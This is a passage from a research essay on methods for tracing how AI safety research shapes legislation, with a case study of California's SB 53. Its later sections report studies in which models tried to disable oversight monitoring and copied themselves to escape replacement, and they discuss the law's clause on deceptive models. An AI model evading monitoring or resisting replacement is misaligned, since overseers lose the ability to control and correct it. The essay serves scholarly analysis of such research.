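
In his main example, a speaker at an earlier House hearing suggested a three-digit credit rating, with each digit showing the chance of default under a different level of market stress. A section of the bill gives almost the same scheme as guidance for a study of credit ratings. Both texts include the words "the third digit represents the default probability under extreme market stress".

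This match is convincing because the idea is so specific, but the program Wilkerson and colleagues used would have discarded the pair before scoring it. It required five shared runs of ten words. The longest run that the two printed passages share is those 11 words, which contain only two (words 1–10 and 2–11).

Lerner also tested whose words were most likely to appear in the bill. The odds that a speech shared text with it were about 1.7 times as high for academics as for other speakers, after allowing for the subject of the speech, campaign donations and whether the speaker lived near Washington. The 95% interval is wide, at roughly 1.2 to 2.4. Donors had no clear advantage.

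Lerner suggested that part of this effect may come from the complexity of what academics discuss. On a technical subject there may be only a few ways to phrase a point, so a witness and a drafter are more likely to use the same words by chance. The effect therefore doesn't prove that Congress listens to academics.

Committee leaders also choose the witnesses, and Lerner noted that they may do so to support ideas already in a draft. Most of the hearings took place after the House bill appeared in December 2009. A witness in the spring of 2010 could have been quoting the bill, so a researcher would need to check that the wording was missing from earlier versions of the bill. Lerner also accepted that his method cannot find where an idea originated, since a witness may be repeating someone else's.

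The same design would work for California's SB 1047 and SB 53, but not for Executive Order 14110 or the Bletchley Declaration, which had no public hearings. If a phrase from a researcher's testimony first appeared in the next version of the bill, that would be much better evidence of transmission than a match with a published paper, because the people who controlled the text had heard the testimony.

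### When the word stays and the meaning changes

Text comparison can miss a real connection when a law rewords the research. It can also overstate a connection when a law uses a research term without its research meaning. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) found many examples of this second problem in 43 legislative documents on labelling AI-generated content. All of the documents except the EU AI Act came from the United States, and seven of the 43 had become law.

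Computer scientists Fábrega and colleagues define watermarking as embedding a detectable pattern in AI-generated content. Some patterns are visible, like a logo over a photograph, while others are ones that only software can detect. The documents sometimes used the term for only the invisible kind, and sometimes also for metadata (descriptive information attached to a file) or any method of showing where content came from. Five bills used the word without defining it.

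The rules attached to the word "watermark" had changed too. Computer scientists usually describe what a watermarking system does under certain conditions, such as when the model has enough choice of words to hide a pattern in them. But every bill that made AI companies responsible for labelling imposed a broad requirement on their models' output. Ohio's SB 217, for example, would have required a "distinctive watermark" on any content that a model produced. Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet. If a user asks a chatbot for a single vowel, there are only five possible answers, which is too few to hide a pattern in.

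A search for "watermark" would connect all of these bills to the research, and embeddings would probably do the same because the sentences share a subject. The word may well have come from computer science, but the legal duty did not come from the technical literature in any useful sense, since researchers had described watermarking's limits and the drafters left them out.

By contrast, Fábrega and colleagues found that most of the documents used "content provenance" (information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed) in nearly the same way. A stable definition is a better starting point for tracing because departures from it stand out, but the agreement could also mean that legislators were copying one another.

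### When a language model helps to write the law

These methods all take for granted that a person chose the words, which is becoming less safe to assume. Eleven of the 36 school guidance documents that Memon and colleagues studied disclose that their authors used AI in preparing them.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for undisclosed use. They collected 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government sources, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with documents from 2021, before such tools were common. Almost nothing from 2021 was flagged. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing, and the most formal legal documents showed hardly any:

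| Source | Average share of a document flagged in 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper | 14% | 9–21% |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 10% | 4–17% |
| Federal Register documents on AI | 1% | 0–3% |
| China's State Council documents on AI | 1% | 0–2% |

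The Cyberspace Administration is the most relevant of the four because it writes many of China's rules on generative AI. But its documents in the sample also include news and commentary, and one that Pangram flagged in full was an article praising a new policy. So the result doesn't show that AI wrote any of the regulator's rules.

The detector, Pangram, has had little independent testing on Chinese text, and its maker helped fund the study. Detectors can also mistake a local style for AI writing. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) found that applying one benchmark to scientific papers from every country and field produced large distortions, even for papers from before language models existed. Atkinson and O'Bryan reduce this problem by comparing each source with its own past, but a government office can change its style for reasons other than AI use.

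Simpler signs of AI writing have the same weakness. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) reports that em dashes became more common between 2021 and 2025 across 146,239 press releases from members of Congress. Such a trend can suggest that congressional staff are using language models, but it can't show who wrote a particular press release. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) gives the same warning about studies that count words typical of AI.

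If staff do use these tools to draft laws, a phrase could pass from research into an official text without anyone involved having read the research. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, which include research papers. A legislative aide who asked a model to list the main dangers of advanced AI might get back "loss of control" or "power-seeking behaviour" and paste it into a draft. The phrase would have come partly from researchers, but there would be no meeting, citation or testimony to find, and the aide might never have heard of the field. This is an inference from how language models work. Atkinson and O'Bryan measured whether text looked machine-written and did not test where any phrase came from.

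Researchers use the same tools. Memon and colleagues disclosed using language models for light editing, and Atkinson and O'Bryan disclosed using them to help draft their paper. A paper and a law could therefore share a phrase because both authors got it from the same model.

AI-assisted drafting is unlikely to explain much of the wording in the executive order or the Bletchley Declaration, both from 2023. Atkinson and O'Bryan did not test documents from that year, but they found almost no sign of AI writing in the Federal Register's documents on AI even in 2024. It is a more serious possibility for SB 53 and later laws. To check, a researcher could take a model whose training ended before the bill appeared and ask it several times, in neutral terms, to draft the same clause. If it regularly produced the disputed phrase, finding that phrase in the law would be weaker evidence that the drafters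 had read the research.

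## Counting citations to research in policy documents

Text comparison fails when a drafter puts an idea entirely into new words, but a citation can still name the research. Researchers can now count policy citations in bulk. These are references to research works in government, legislative or think-tank documents.

The main tool for counting policy citations to research is Overton, a searchable index of policy documents that opened in 2019. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 17.5 million documents Overton held in June 2025.

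### How Overton finds a citation

Overton collects documents from 2,534 sources. It accepts anything "written primarily for or by policymakers" that a policy-focused organisation publishes, so it covers think tanks and campaigning organisations as well as governments.

Overton's software searches the full text of each policy document for anything that looks like a reference and picks out details such as the title and year. It looks these up in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and stores the matching work's DOI, a permanent code that identifies it. For references to other policy documents, it searches Overton's collection instead.

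A citation can be missed at any of these steps. Overton may not hold the document, the software may not recognise the reference, or the cited work may have no DOI. The software can usually match a footnote that gives an article's authors, title and year, but not a phrase such as "researchers at Stanford have found", which doesn't identify a paper. The software also works best on Western-style references, so Chinese AI policies may appear to cite less research than they do.

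Overton's developers preferred to miss some citations rather than record false ones. A citation in the database is therefore good evidence that the document refers to the work, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Most documents cite nothing

Murat and colleagues found at least one reference to scholarly work in only 7.7% of the documents. The share varied greatly with the type of source:

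| Source | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Others, including NGOs and a collection of clinical guidelines | 0.3% | 68.3% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that governments published only about half of the documents that cite research. So if 20 policy documents cite a paper, many of them may be think-tank reports.

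Overton can count one think tank's citation of another's paper as a policy citation, even if no official has read either document. This is a particular problem for AI safety, because some of the think tanks that write for governments also produce the research. Anyone tracing a law should exclude documents that public bodies didn't publish, or at least count them separately.

Changes over time can also mislead. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, used the Overton database as it stood in June 2020, when 14.5% of its 2.73 million documents cited research. By 2025 that share had roughly halved, but the number of documents citing research had more than tripled. Overton had added many government documents, which seldom cite anything, so the lower share is poor evidence that policymakers lost interest in science.

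Fang and colleagues also found that 3.9% of 18.3 million papers published between 2010 and 2019 were cited in at least one policy document. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities but only 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. For conference papers, a major form of publication in computer science, it was about 0.4%.

Overton similarly puts the overall share of papers cited in policy documents at generally under 6%, ranging from 0.1% in drama and theatre to 47% in development studies. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, judged that the database had enough citations for serious analysis of topics such as health, economics, social care and the environment. Their list doesn't include computer science, even though Adie works for Overton and so had reason to present its coverage favourably.

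Policy citations also take years to build up. In Fang's data, 6.5% of the papers from 2010 had a policy citation, compared with 0.8% of those from 2019. A count made soon after a law passes will therefore probably be low, however much the research contributed to the law.

### Citations depend on who runs the committee

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) used Overton to compare how the two main US parties cite science. Their sample included 49,345 congressional documents, covering every committee report from 1995 to 2021 and every committee hearing from 2001 to 2021. It also included 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. The documents contained 424,199 references to scientific work.

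Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science under Democratic control as under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

To check that the gap did not simply reflect differences between committees, the team followed committees whose control switched from one party to the other. When control passed from Republicans to Democrats, a committee's documents contained on average 196 more citations to science in the following two-year Congress. No comparable jump occurred in the Congresses before a switch.

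The parties also cited mostly different papers, and only 5–6% of the papers had citations from both. Some of this low overlap is unavoidable, since a paper with a single citation cannot have one from each party. To allow for that, the researchers shuffled the party labels on the citations at random, keeping the number of citations that each paper received and each party made. If each party made half of all citations, for example, a paper with two citations would have one from each party about half the time. In the shuffled data, 12–13% of the papers had citations from both parties, about twice the real figure.

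Furnas and Wang (2026) studied the same documents in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* and found that 6.7% of the papers were cited by both sides, compared with an expected 14.1%. Their methods section describes the sample as papers with at least two policy citations. But the 2025 study found a much higher overlap among such papers (31% in Congress and 21% among think tanks), so the 6.7% is probably a share of all cited papers. Computer science was among the most divided fields, with only 20–25% of the expected overlap.

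These differences matter when using citations to measure influence over time. Suppose that citations to AI safety papers in US Senate committee documents fell after January 2025, when control passed from Democrats to Republicans. The new chairs might take the research just as seriously but cite less of everything. Better approaches would be to measure AI safety papers as a share of all the research a committee cites, or to compare periods when the same party ran it. Even the share could change for reasons unrelated to influence, because the parties choose different papers on the same subject. Furnas and colleagues found that two think-tank reports on the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them, only one of which appeared in both.

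Democrats controlled both chambers of California's legislature while it considered SB 1047 and SB 53, so no change in party control complicates a comparison of the two bills.

### Preprints, blog posts and company documents

Much AI safety research never appears in a journal. Researchers publish it as preprints (papers put online before peer review), forum posts and company documents. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that suggested a compute threshold, came out as a preprint on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. arXiv registers its DOIs with an agency other than Crossref, so a Crossref search may miss an arXiv paper unless a journal or conference has also published it. Blog posts usually have no DOI.

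Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, give a sense of how much a search like this could miss. They collected 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to US federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the references, then matched them by preprint identifier as well as by DOI and title.

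Tran and colleagues could classify the status of 4,451 citations to research articles, of which 41.9% were to preprints. Of the distinct preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Websites were a larger category than research articles. That category could easily include company safety policies and researchers' blog posts, and Tran and colleagues list not knowing what the websites contain as a limitation.

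By contrast, in Furnas and colleagues' data, preprints made up less than 2% of the papers cited by only one party's congressional committees. The comparison is rough, because the committee documents cover every subject and end in 2021. Still, a method that works well for medicine could badly undercount AI research.

Tran and colleagues compare their figure with one from Suh and Byrne, who found that preprint citations in the academic literature on AI policy rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Tran and colleagues mistakenly describe these as citations in AI policy documents. In a closely related study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) state that they did not look at official documents. They searched an academic database for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy", then counted those that cited at least one arXiv preprint. For the United States,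 the share rose from 2.8% in 2015 to 50.4% in 2023 and fell to 37.8% in 2024.

This is good evidence that academics who write about AI policy rely on preprints, but it doesn't show that officials do. It also measures something different from Tran's figure, which is a share of citations. A paper that cites 99 journal articles and one preprint counts fully towards Suh's percentage, even though only 1% of its citations are to preprints.

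No one appears to have published a count of how often policy documents cite AI safety papers. The closest is *MAIR* (2021), which checked 196 policy documents on AI for references to 164,105 arXiv papers. To avoid relying on DOIs, its program searched each document for a paper's preprint identifier, or for its title together with an author's name. It found 202 links, from 37 documents to 146 papers.

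A researcher could reuse this method with a list of AI safety papers, adding forum posts and company policies identified by title and web address. Citation counts for individual works would probably be low. At the rate Fang and colleagues found for mathematics and computer science, about nine in every thousand papers would have a policy citation, so a count of zero would be normal even for a good paper.

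### From paper to report to bill

Even a perfect database would find few research citations in laws, because a statute sets out what people must do and legislators usually give their reasons elsewhere. Murat and colleagues found that documents on legal topics were the least likely to cite research, and more likely to cite other policy documents. The closest examples to a research citation are SB 53's praise for the California working group and the EU AI Act's mention of "international approaches".

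The citations are more likely to be in the papers that legislators had in front of them, such as the staff analyses of SB 53, or in the reports that those papers cite. This creates a two-step chain, in which a bill's file cites a report and the report cites a research paper. To follow one backwards, a researcher can:

1. Find the earliest version of the bill that contains the provision, and note its date.
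2. List the reports that the bill's findings, staff analyses and hearing testimony mention, and keep those that the drafters could have seen by that date.
3. Find the passage in each report that deals with the same subject, and look up the works cited there.
4. Read those works to check that they contain the idea.

To trace SB 53's list of dangers to research, a reader would go from the bill's findings to the California report, then to the *International AI Safety Report*, and finally to the research papers it cites. This chain holds only if the drafters added the list after they could have seen the California report. Comparing the bill's successive versions should show whether they did.

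The third step keeps the search narrow. If a bill's file mentions ten reports and each cites 200 works, the reports link the bill to as many as 2,000 works. Almost any well-known AI safety paper could be among them, so finding one in a bibliography is weak evidence that it influenced the bill. A footnote that cites the paper for a definition or number that later appeared in the bill is much stronger evidence.

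Overton can automate part of this, because it also records references between policy documents and found at least one such reference in 10.6% of them. But the report that links the research to the law has to be in the database, and errors add up with each link, as they do in chains of matching text. Tran and colleagues tested their own software on documents that people had labelled, and it found 81% of footnotes and bibliography entries. At that rate, it would find both links of a chain about 66% of the time, before any losses in matching each reference to a publication.

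Citation chains are still worth following because the report in the middle can reach far more officials than the original paper. In related work, Furnas and Wang found that think-tank documents citing papers used by both parties later received 36.9% more policy citations than those citing only one side's papers, after allowing for subject, year and several other differences. They don't claim that the choice of papers caused this, and a well-researched report could attract more readers for other reasons.

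### Source, support or courtesy

A complete chain of citations shows that the drafters could have found a work. Whether they took the idea from it depends partly on why someone cited it.

Furnas and colleagues mention a distinction between "substantive" uses of science, which inform a decision, and "strategic" uses, which defend a position. They add "conceptual" uses, in which research changes how policymakers think about a subject. A cited work may be the source of a provision, or it may have been cited to support a decision already made or to acknowledge people who contributed. Conceptual influence may leave no citation.

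Policy documents probably cite sources out of courtesy more often than one might expect. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text of the rule did not change, so the citation was not a sign of influence on the text. According to Love, agencies cite comments, including ones they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court.

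The place and date of a citation help to tell these uses apart, though only as rules of thumb:

| Use | Likely place | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Beside a specific number, definition or mechanism that the cited work also contains | The work was available before the first draft of the provision |
| Support | Beside a general claim about a risk or benefit, often with several other works | The citation appears after the provision was already in the text |
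| Courtesy | In acknowledgements, lists of contributors or replies to comments | Any time |

It also matters who wrote the passage containing the citation. The congressional documents in Furnas and colleagues' study are mainly hearing transcripts and witness statements, so witnesses may have made many of the citations. In Tran's collection, 56% of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of these self-citations. An AI safety organisation's paper may therefore be in the official record only because the organisation put it there.

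Comparing versions of a document can show when a citation was added. *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2019) did this for a major rule proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency. It compared the research cited in the agency's impact analysis, its official assessment of the rule's likely effects, before and after the public commented. The same comparison would work for successive staff analyses of a bill. If a paper first appears in the fourth analysis but the provision was in the first version of the bill, the paper seems more likely to have been cited to support the provision than to have been its source.

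The date of a citation doesn't show when the drafter read the paper. A drafter may have known a paper for a year before a colleague added the footnote. Staff can also start with an idea and then search for a paper to cite in support of it. If the paper they choose is older than the bill and they cite it beside the right clause, it will look as though the idea came from the paper.

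## Reading drafts and committee papers: California's frontier AI law

Comparing successive drafts of a law helps with this problem, because a provision that was in a bill before a report came out is unlikely to have come from that report. California's SB 53 is a good case because committee staff explained the main changes in writing, and legislators name a source in the law's findings, the expert working group that Governor Newsom set up after he vetoed Senator Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047.

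### From veto to signature

In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a report. Bommasani and colleagues wrote it, releasing a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. They did not argue for or against any particular bill.

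Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. LegiScan records seven amended versions, dated 27 February, 27 March, 23 May, 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

The version of 8 July came three weeks after the final report and greatly enlarged the bill, which until then had largely been meant to protect whistleblowers. Wiener announced that he was "expanding my AI bill into a broader effort to boost transparency", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

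| Provision | 27 March | 8 July | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes, including contractors | Yes, but only for employees who handle safety risks |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety plan | No | "Safety and security protocol" | "Frontier AI framework" |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes, with fewer details from smaller companies |
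| Duty to report serious incidents | No | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Deception by a model counts as an incident | No | Yes | Only if it shows a greater risk of catastrophe |

The March column is based on the summary that Senate Judiciary Committee staff (2025) wrote for a hearing on 8 April. The summary covers only the computing cluster and the whistleblower protections, although the working group's draft had been public since mid-March.

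The whistleblower protections are very unlikely to have come from the report, because they predate its draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* (2025) lists them in the bill as introduced in January, while MultiState dates the whistleblower bill to February, the month of the first amendments. SB 1047 had contained both whistleblower protections and a plan for a computing cluster, so Wiener probably carried them over from that bill.

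The other four provisions are in the July version but not in the March summary. This timing is consistent with their coming from the report, but it isn't enough to show that they did.

### Findings copied from the report

The bill's findings, the statements of fact and purpose at its start, are the best evidence that the drafters worked from the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted the July text in its analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Six of the findings in that text repeat sentences from the report almost word for word, five from its list of key principles and one from its chapter on energy companies.

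The table below gives the longest run of words that each finding shares with the report, counting "AI" and "artificial intelligence" as the same word.

| Subject of the finding | 8 July | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' internal research | 27 | 9 |
| Aligning companies' incentives | 24 | 24 |
| Balancing benefits and risks | 15 | 13 |
| Benefits of greater transparency | 13 | 6 |
| Incident reporting systems | 12 | 10 |
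| Ways to increase transparency | 10 | 10 |

These matches are too long and too numerous to be a coincidence. The drafters almost certainly copied from the report or its March draft.

Someone who compared the report with only the enacted law would find less shared wording. In July, the bill's finding on internal research contained a warning about an "information asymmetry" between companies and the public. By September, legislators had rewritten it to say that more information would improve public trust. The rewritten sentence no longer shares any run of ten words with the report, so the filter that Wilkerson and colleagues used on the Affordable Care Act would have discarded it.

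Bommasani and colleagues had named three ways to increase transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The drafters also left third-party evaluations out of the sentence they copied into the finding, apparently because the July bill did not require any.

The same finding shows that copied wording does not prove where a provision came from. It uses the report's words to justify whistleblower protections that were in the bill before the report existed.

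The finding on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control also changed. Bommasani and colleagues had called the evidence for these risks "unclear but growing". In the July version, legislators kept "growing evidence" but dropped "unclear", which made the claim sound firmer. In the enacted version, they wrote only that "there is concern".

### Transparency and incident reporting

In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the recommendations of the Working Group Report". For most of the bill's new duties, staff quoted a passage from the report that recommends something similar.

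Some of these matches are more convincing than others, because almost anyone who wanted to regulate AI might have called for more transparency. Two details are harder to explain without the report:

- **Who reports incidents.** Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system in which developers must report and users may. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents and any member of the public may do so.
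- **How to update the definitions.** The working group compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check. The law tells California's Department of Technology to consider the same three things, in the same order, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

In a letter that the committee reprinted, Secure AI Project and other supporters of SB 53 similarly matched the bill's main provisions to passages in the report. Secure AI Project was one of the bill's sponsors, along with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, sponsors are outside organisations that promote a bill and often help to draft it.

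The bill's supporters also wrote that parts of the required safety plans follow the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Bommasani and colleagues used the 2024 edition as evidence that disclosure was poor. On average, the 14 developers scored 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models in use. If the supporters were right, transparency research shaped the contents of the safety plans as well as the argument for requiring them. But they were trying to win votes for the bill, so they had a reason to emphasise links to respected research.

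Most of these duties had also appeared in earlier bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which had passed both houses of the state legislature by the July hearing, contained both duties. Bommasani and colleagues discussed both bills in their report. Wiener may therefore have been returning to his own earlier proposals, using the report to support them.

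The report better explains how SB 53 differs from those bills. For example, the committee noted that SB 53 required a public report on each released model, which the working group had recommended and the RAISE Act lacked.

At least one change that the committee linked to the report seems to go against it. In July, Wiener agreed to limit the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. Staff presented this as a response to the working group's concerns about relying on computing power alone, and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its transparency proposal. But the working group had called general thresholds based on developer size "generally undesirable". Business groups quoted that passage in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted in September. By then the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million.

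### What the July analysis cites

The July committee analysis has 49 footnotes. Fourteen cite the California report and at least eight cite the *International AI Safety Report*. The rest include:

- five research papers, on chatbots' powers of persuasion, their tendency to flatter users, pandemic pathogens, chemical weapons, and AI models that scheme against their developers;
- documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own models;
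- a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised by the Center for AI Safety, and a textbook by the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks;
- *AI 2027*, a scenario for the arrival of very powerful AI;
- newspaper and magazine articles.

Staff cite all five research papers in the background section, which describes what AI could do and what might go wrong. In the footnotes to the sections on the bill's provisions and amendments, they cite only the California report, the RAISE Act and Anthropic's proposal. The analysis is therefore direct evidence that legislators' staff used AI safety research to explain the danger, but any link between that research and the bill's legal duties is indirect, through other documents.

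An automated citation search would probably miss much of this. Staff cited four of the five papers as preprints, and many of the other footnotes identify their source only as "Id.", legal shorthand for "the same source as the previous note". One of these cites pages 123–126 of the extinction statement, which is a single sentence long; staff almost certainly meant the *International AI Safety Report*.

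Staff papers can also be wrong about the bill itself. *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a summary of the 2 September version, lists a duty for operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. SB 1047 contained a similar duty, but neither the July text of SB 53 nor the committee's summary of the 5 September version includes one. The most likely explanation is that someone reused an old summary. Anyone who uses a staff paper to date a provision should check it against the text of the bill.

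### The clause on deceptive models

SB 53 treats some deception by AI models as a critical safety incident. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the clause applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.

Researchers had this worry years before the bill. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The idea had reached government by October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 mentioned models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". SB 1047's list of safety incidents, written in 2024, included models that act without a user's request but did not mention deception.

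The drafters could therefore have found the idea in research, in the federal order or in the working group's report. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that advanced systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives".

The clause does not apply to deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, developers would have to report the results of their own safety tests, which might discourage them from running any. The exception is good evidence that the drafters knew researchers deliberately test models for deception, but they could have learned about these tests from the report, a sponsor, an AI company or a newspaper.

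The clause became much narrower between July and September:

| | 8 July | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any foundation model of a large developer | Only models above the law's compute threshold |
| Deception covered | Any that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring | Only deception that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The law limits "catastrophic risk" to mass casualties or enormous damage to property. Suppose a model secretly switched off a monitoring program to finish a harmless task sooner. The July version would have required the developer to report this, but the enacted version probably would not.

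The new condition resembles one in SB 1047, which counted an event as a safety incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The clause may therefore combine a danger that researchers described with a limit from the older bill.

In July, business groups complained that the definitions of incidents were vague. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed narrower definitions among the changes made to satisfy opponents. But none of the letters reprinted in the committee's two analyses mentions the deception clause, so the file doesn't show who asked for the change.

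Even after the change, deception is the only type of critical safety incident that developers must report before any harm occurs. The July version also covered any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The enacted law covers theft only if someone is killed or injured.

### From a legal duty back to an experiment

A related duty has a better-documented source. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The path back to research has three steps:

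1. **The committee's analysis.** To explain why the bill covered internal use, committee staff quoted a passage of the working group's report that contains the words "circumventing oversight mechanisms" and calls for oversight of internal testing.
2. **The working group's report.** Bommasani and colleagues based that passage on several experiments. In one, OpenAI's o1 model was led to believe that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down if it pursued its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time.
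3. **The research.** The report took the 5% figure from OpenAI's published safety information on o1. OpenAI had drawn on tests by Meinke and colleagues, who described them in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*.

The committee's staff also cited the paper by Meinke and colleagues directly, for an experiment in which a model due to be replaced copied itself to the new model's computer. The paper therefore reached the legislature by at least two routes.

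This is strong evidence that the law drew on the report. Both use the same phrase about the same subject, the report came first, and staff quoted the passage to explain the duty.

But the claim became more general on its way into the law. Meinke and colleagues reported what particular models did in staged tests. Bommasani and colleagues called the results part of "a concerning pattern", but added that none of the cases was likely to show an immediate risk. The law mentions only the general danger.

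The experiments also gave a reason for the duty, but the duty itself did not come from them. To support rules on internal use, Bommasani and colleagues pointed to biosecurity, where regulations cover research inside a laboratory whether or not the laboratory releases anything. So even this well-documented provision seems to draw on both AI safety research and a regulatory idea from another field.

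### The duty to publish a frontier AI framework

The name "frontier AI framework" is newer than the duty it describes. In July, the bill called the document a "safety and security protocol", as SB 1047 had done. The July and enacted versions both define it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Someone who searched only for the new name would date the duty to September 2025, at least two months too late.

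Legislators credited the practice to AI companies. In the July findings, they wrote that developers had "voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols. In the enacted findings, they called the frameworks an established industry practice but added that not all developers disclosed enough.

Anthropic agreed in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September, writing that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It gave its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. A company that already follows a practice has an interest in making its competitors follow it too, but the claim doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, because Bommasani and colleagues had also noted that many AI companies publish safety frameworks.

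In these frameworks, developers must explain how they set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they take extra precautions. The text of 8 July did not include this requirement. For the hearing on 16 July, committee staff proposed adding it. They quoted Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini, which described how close the models were to such thresholds. Staff had found both quotations in the working group's report. Wiener agreed to the amendment, and the enacted law includes the requirement.

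The immediate source of this requirement is therefore industry practice, which reached the committee through the report. The practice may well have an earlier source, since Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, a research organisation now called METR, for help in developing its first Responsible Scaling Policy when it published the policy in September 2023. The legislative file contains nothing about this, because legislators who wanted to make a practice compulsory had little reason to ask where companies had got it. Tracing the idea further would mean studying how the companies wrote their policies.

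### Who wrote the law, and was the credit political?

The drafts show when wording changed but rarely who changed it. Wiener is the bill's official author, but any sentence could have come from his staff, a sponsor, a committee, the governor's office or the legislature's lawyers. The July analysis names its preparer, John Bennett, but it describes many amendments that "the author has agreed to" without saying who first suggested each one.

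The drafts also don't show why legislators gave the working group so much credit. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and commissioned the group's report, and he would decide whether to sign SB 53. Anyone who wanted his signature had a good reason to present the bill as his own experts' advice, whatever its real source.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups that opposed SB 53 also used the report. They argued that the bill departed from the working group's findings, and quoted the report against the bill's disclosure rules. When both sides cite the same report, the citations are weak evidence of where either side got its ideas.

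The history of the bill's independent audit requirement also suggests that politics played a part. Bommasani and colleagues considered third-party assessment of AI risks essential, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited them in July when it added a requirement for annual audits from 2030. By 5 September the requirement was gone, and the committee listed its removal among the concessions to opponents. The committee then described the bill as including "some of" the working group's recommendations, whereas in July it had referred to "major provisions and recommendations".

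Yet the legislature's praise for the report became more explicit over the same period. The enacted law includes a finding, absent from the July text, that cites the report by name as evidence that AI models are becoming more capable and potentially dangerous. The finding does not attribute any of the law's duties to the report.

But political cover can't easily explain why the drafters copied the three criteria for updating the law's definitions. Such obscure technical details would have won few votes, so the drafters had little reason to copy them unless they found them useful.

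The most informative missing document would be a private draft of the July amendments from before 18 March. If that draft already contained the transparency and incident-reporting duties, Wiener's office probably chose them before seeing the working group's advice. If the duties first appeared in drafts written after the group's report came out, the evidence that they came from the report would be much stronger.

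## Tracing terms in summit declarations

Private drafts matter even more for international declarations, because negotiators seldom publish their drafts. Unlike SB 53, the Bletchley Declaration appeared only in its final form. It is also short, at about 1,300 words according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). Because every delegation must agree, negotiators tend to remove precise terms that one government dislikes, and these are often the terms that would have pointed to a source.

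### Where drafts and dates turn up

A host has to send its draft declaration to the other participants, some of which keep public document registers. The European Union is the most useful one to check, because the Commission needs the member states' approval before it endorses even a non-binding text for the Union.

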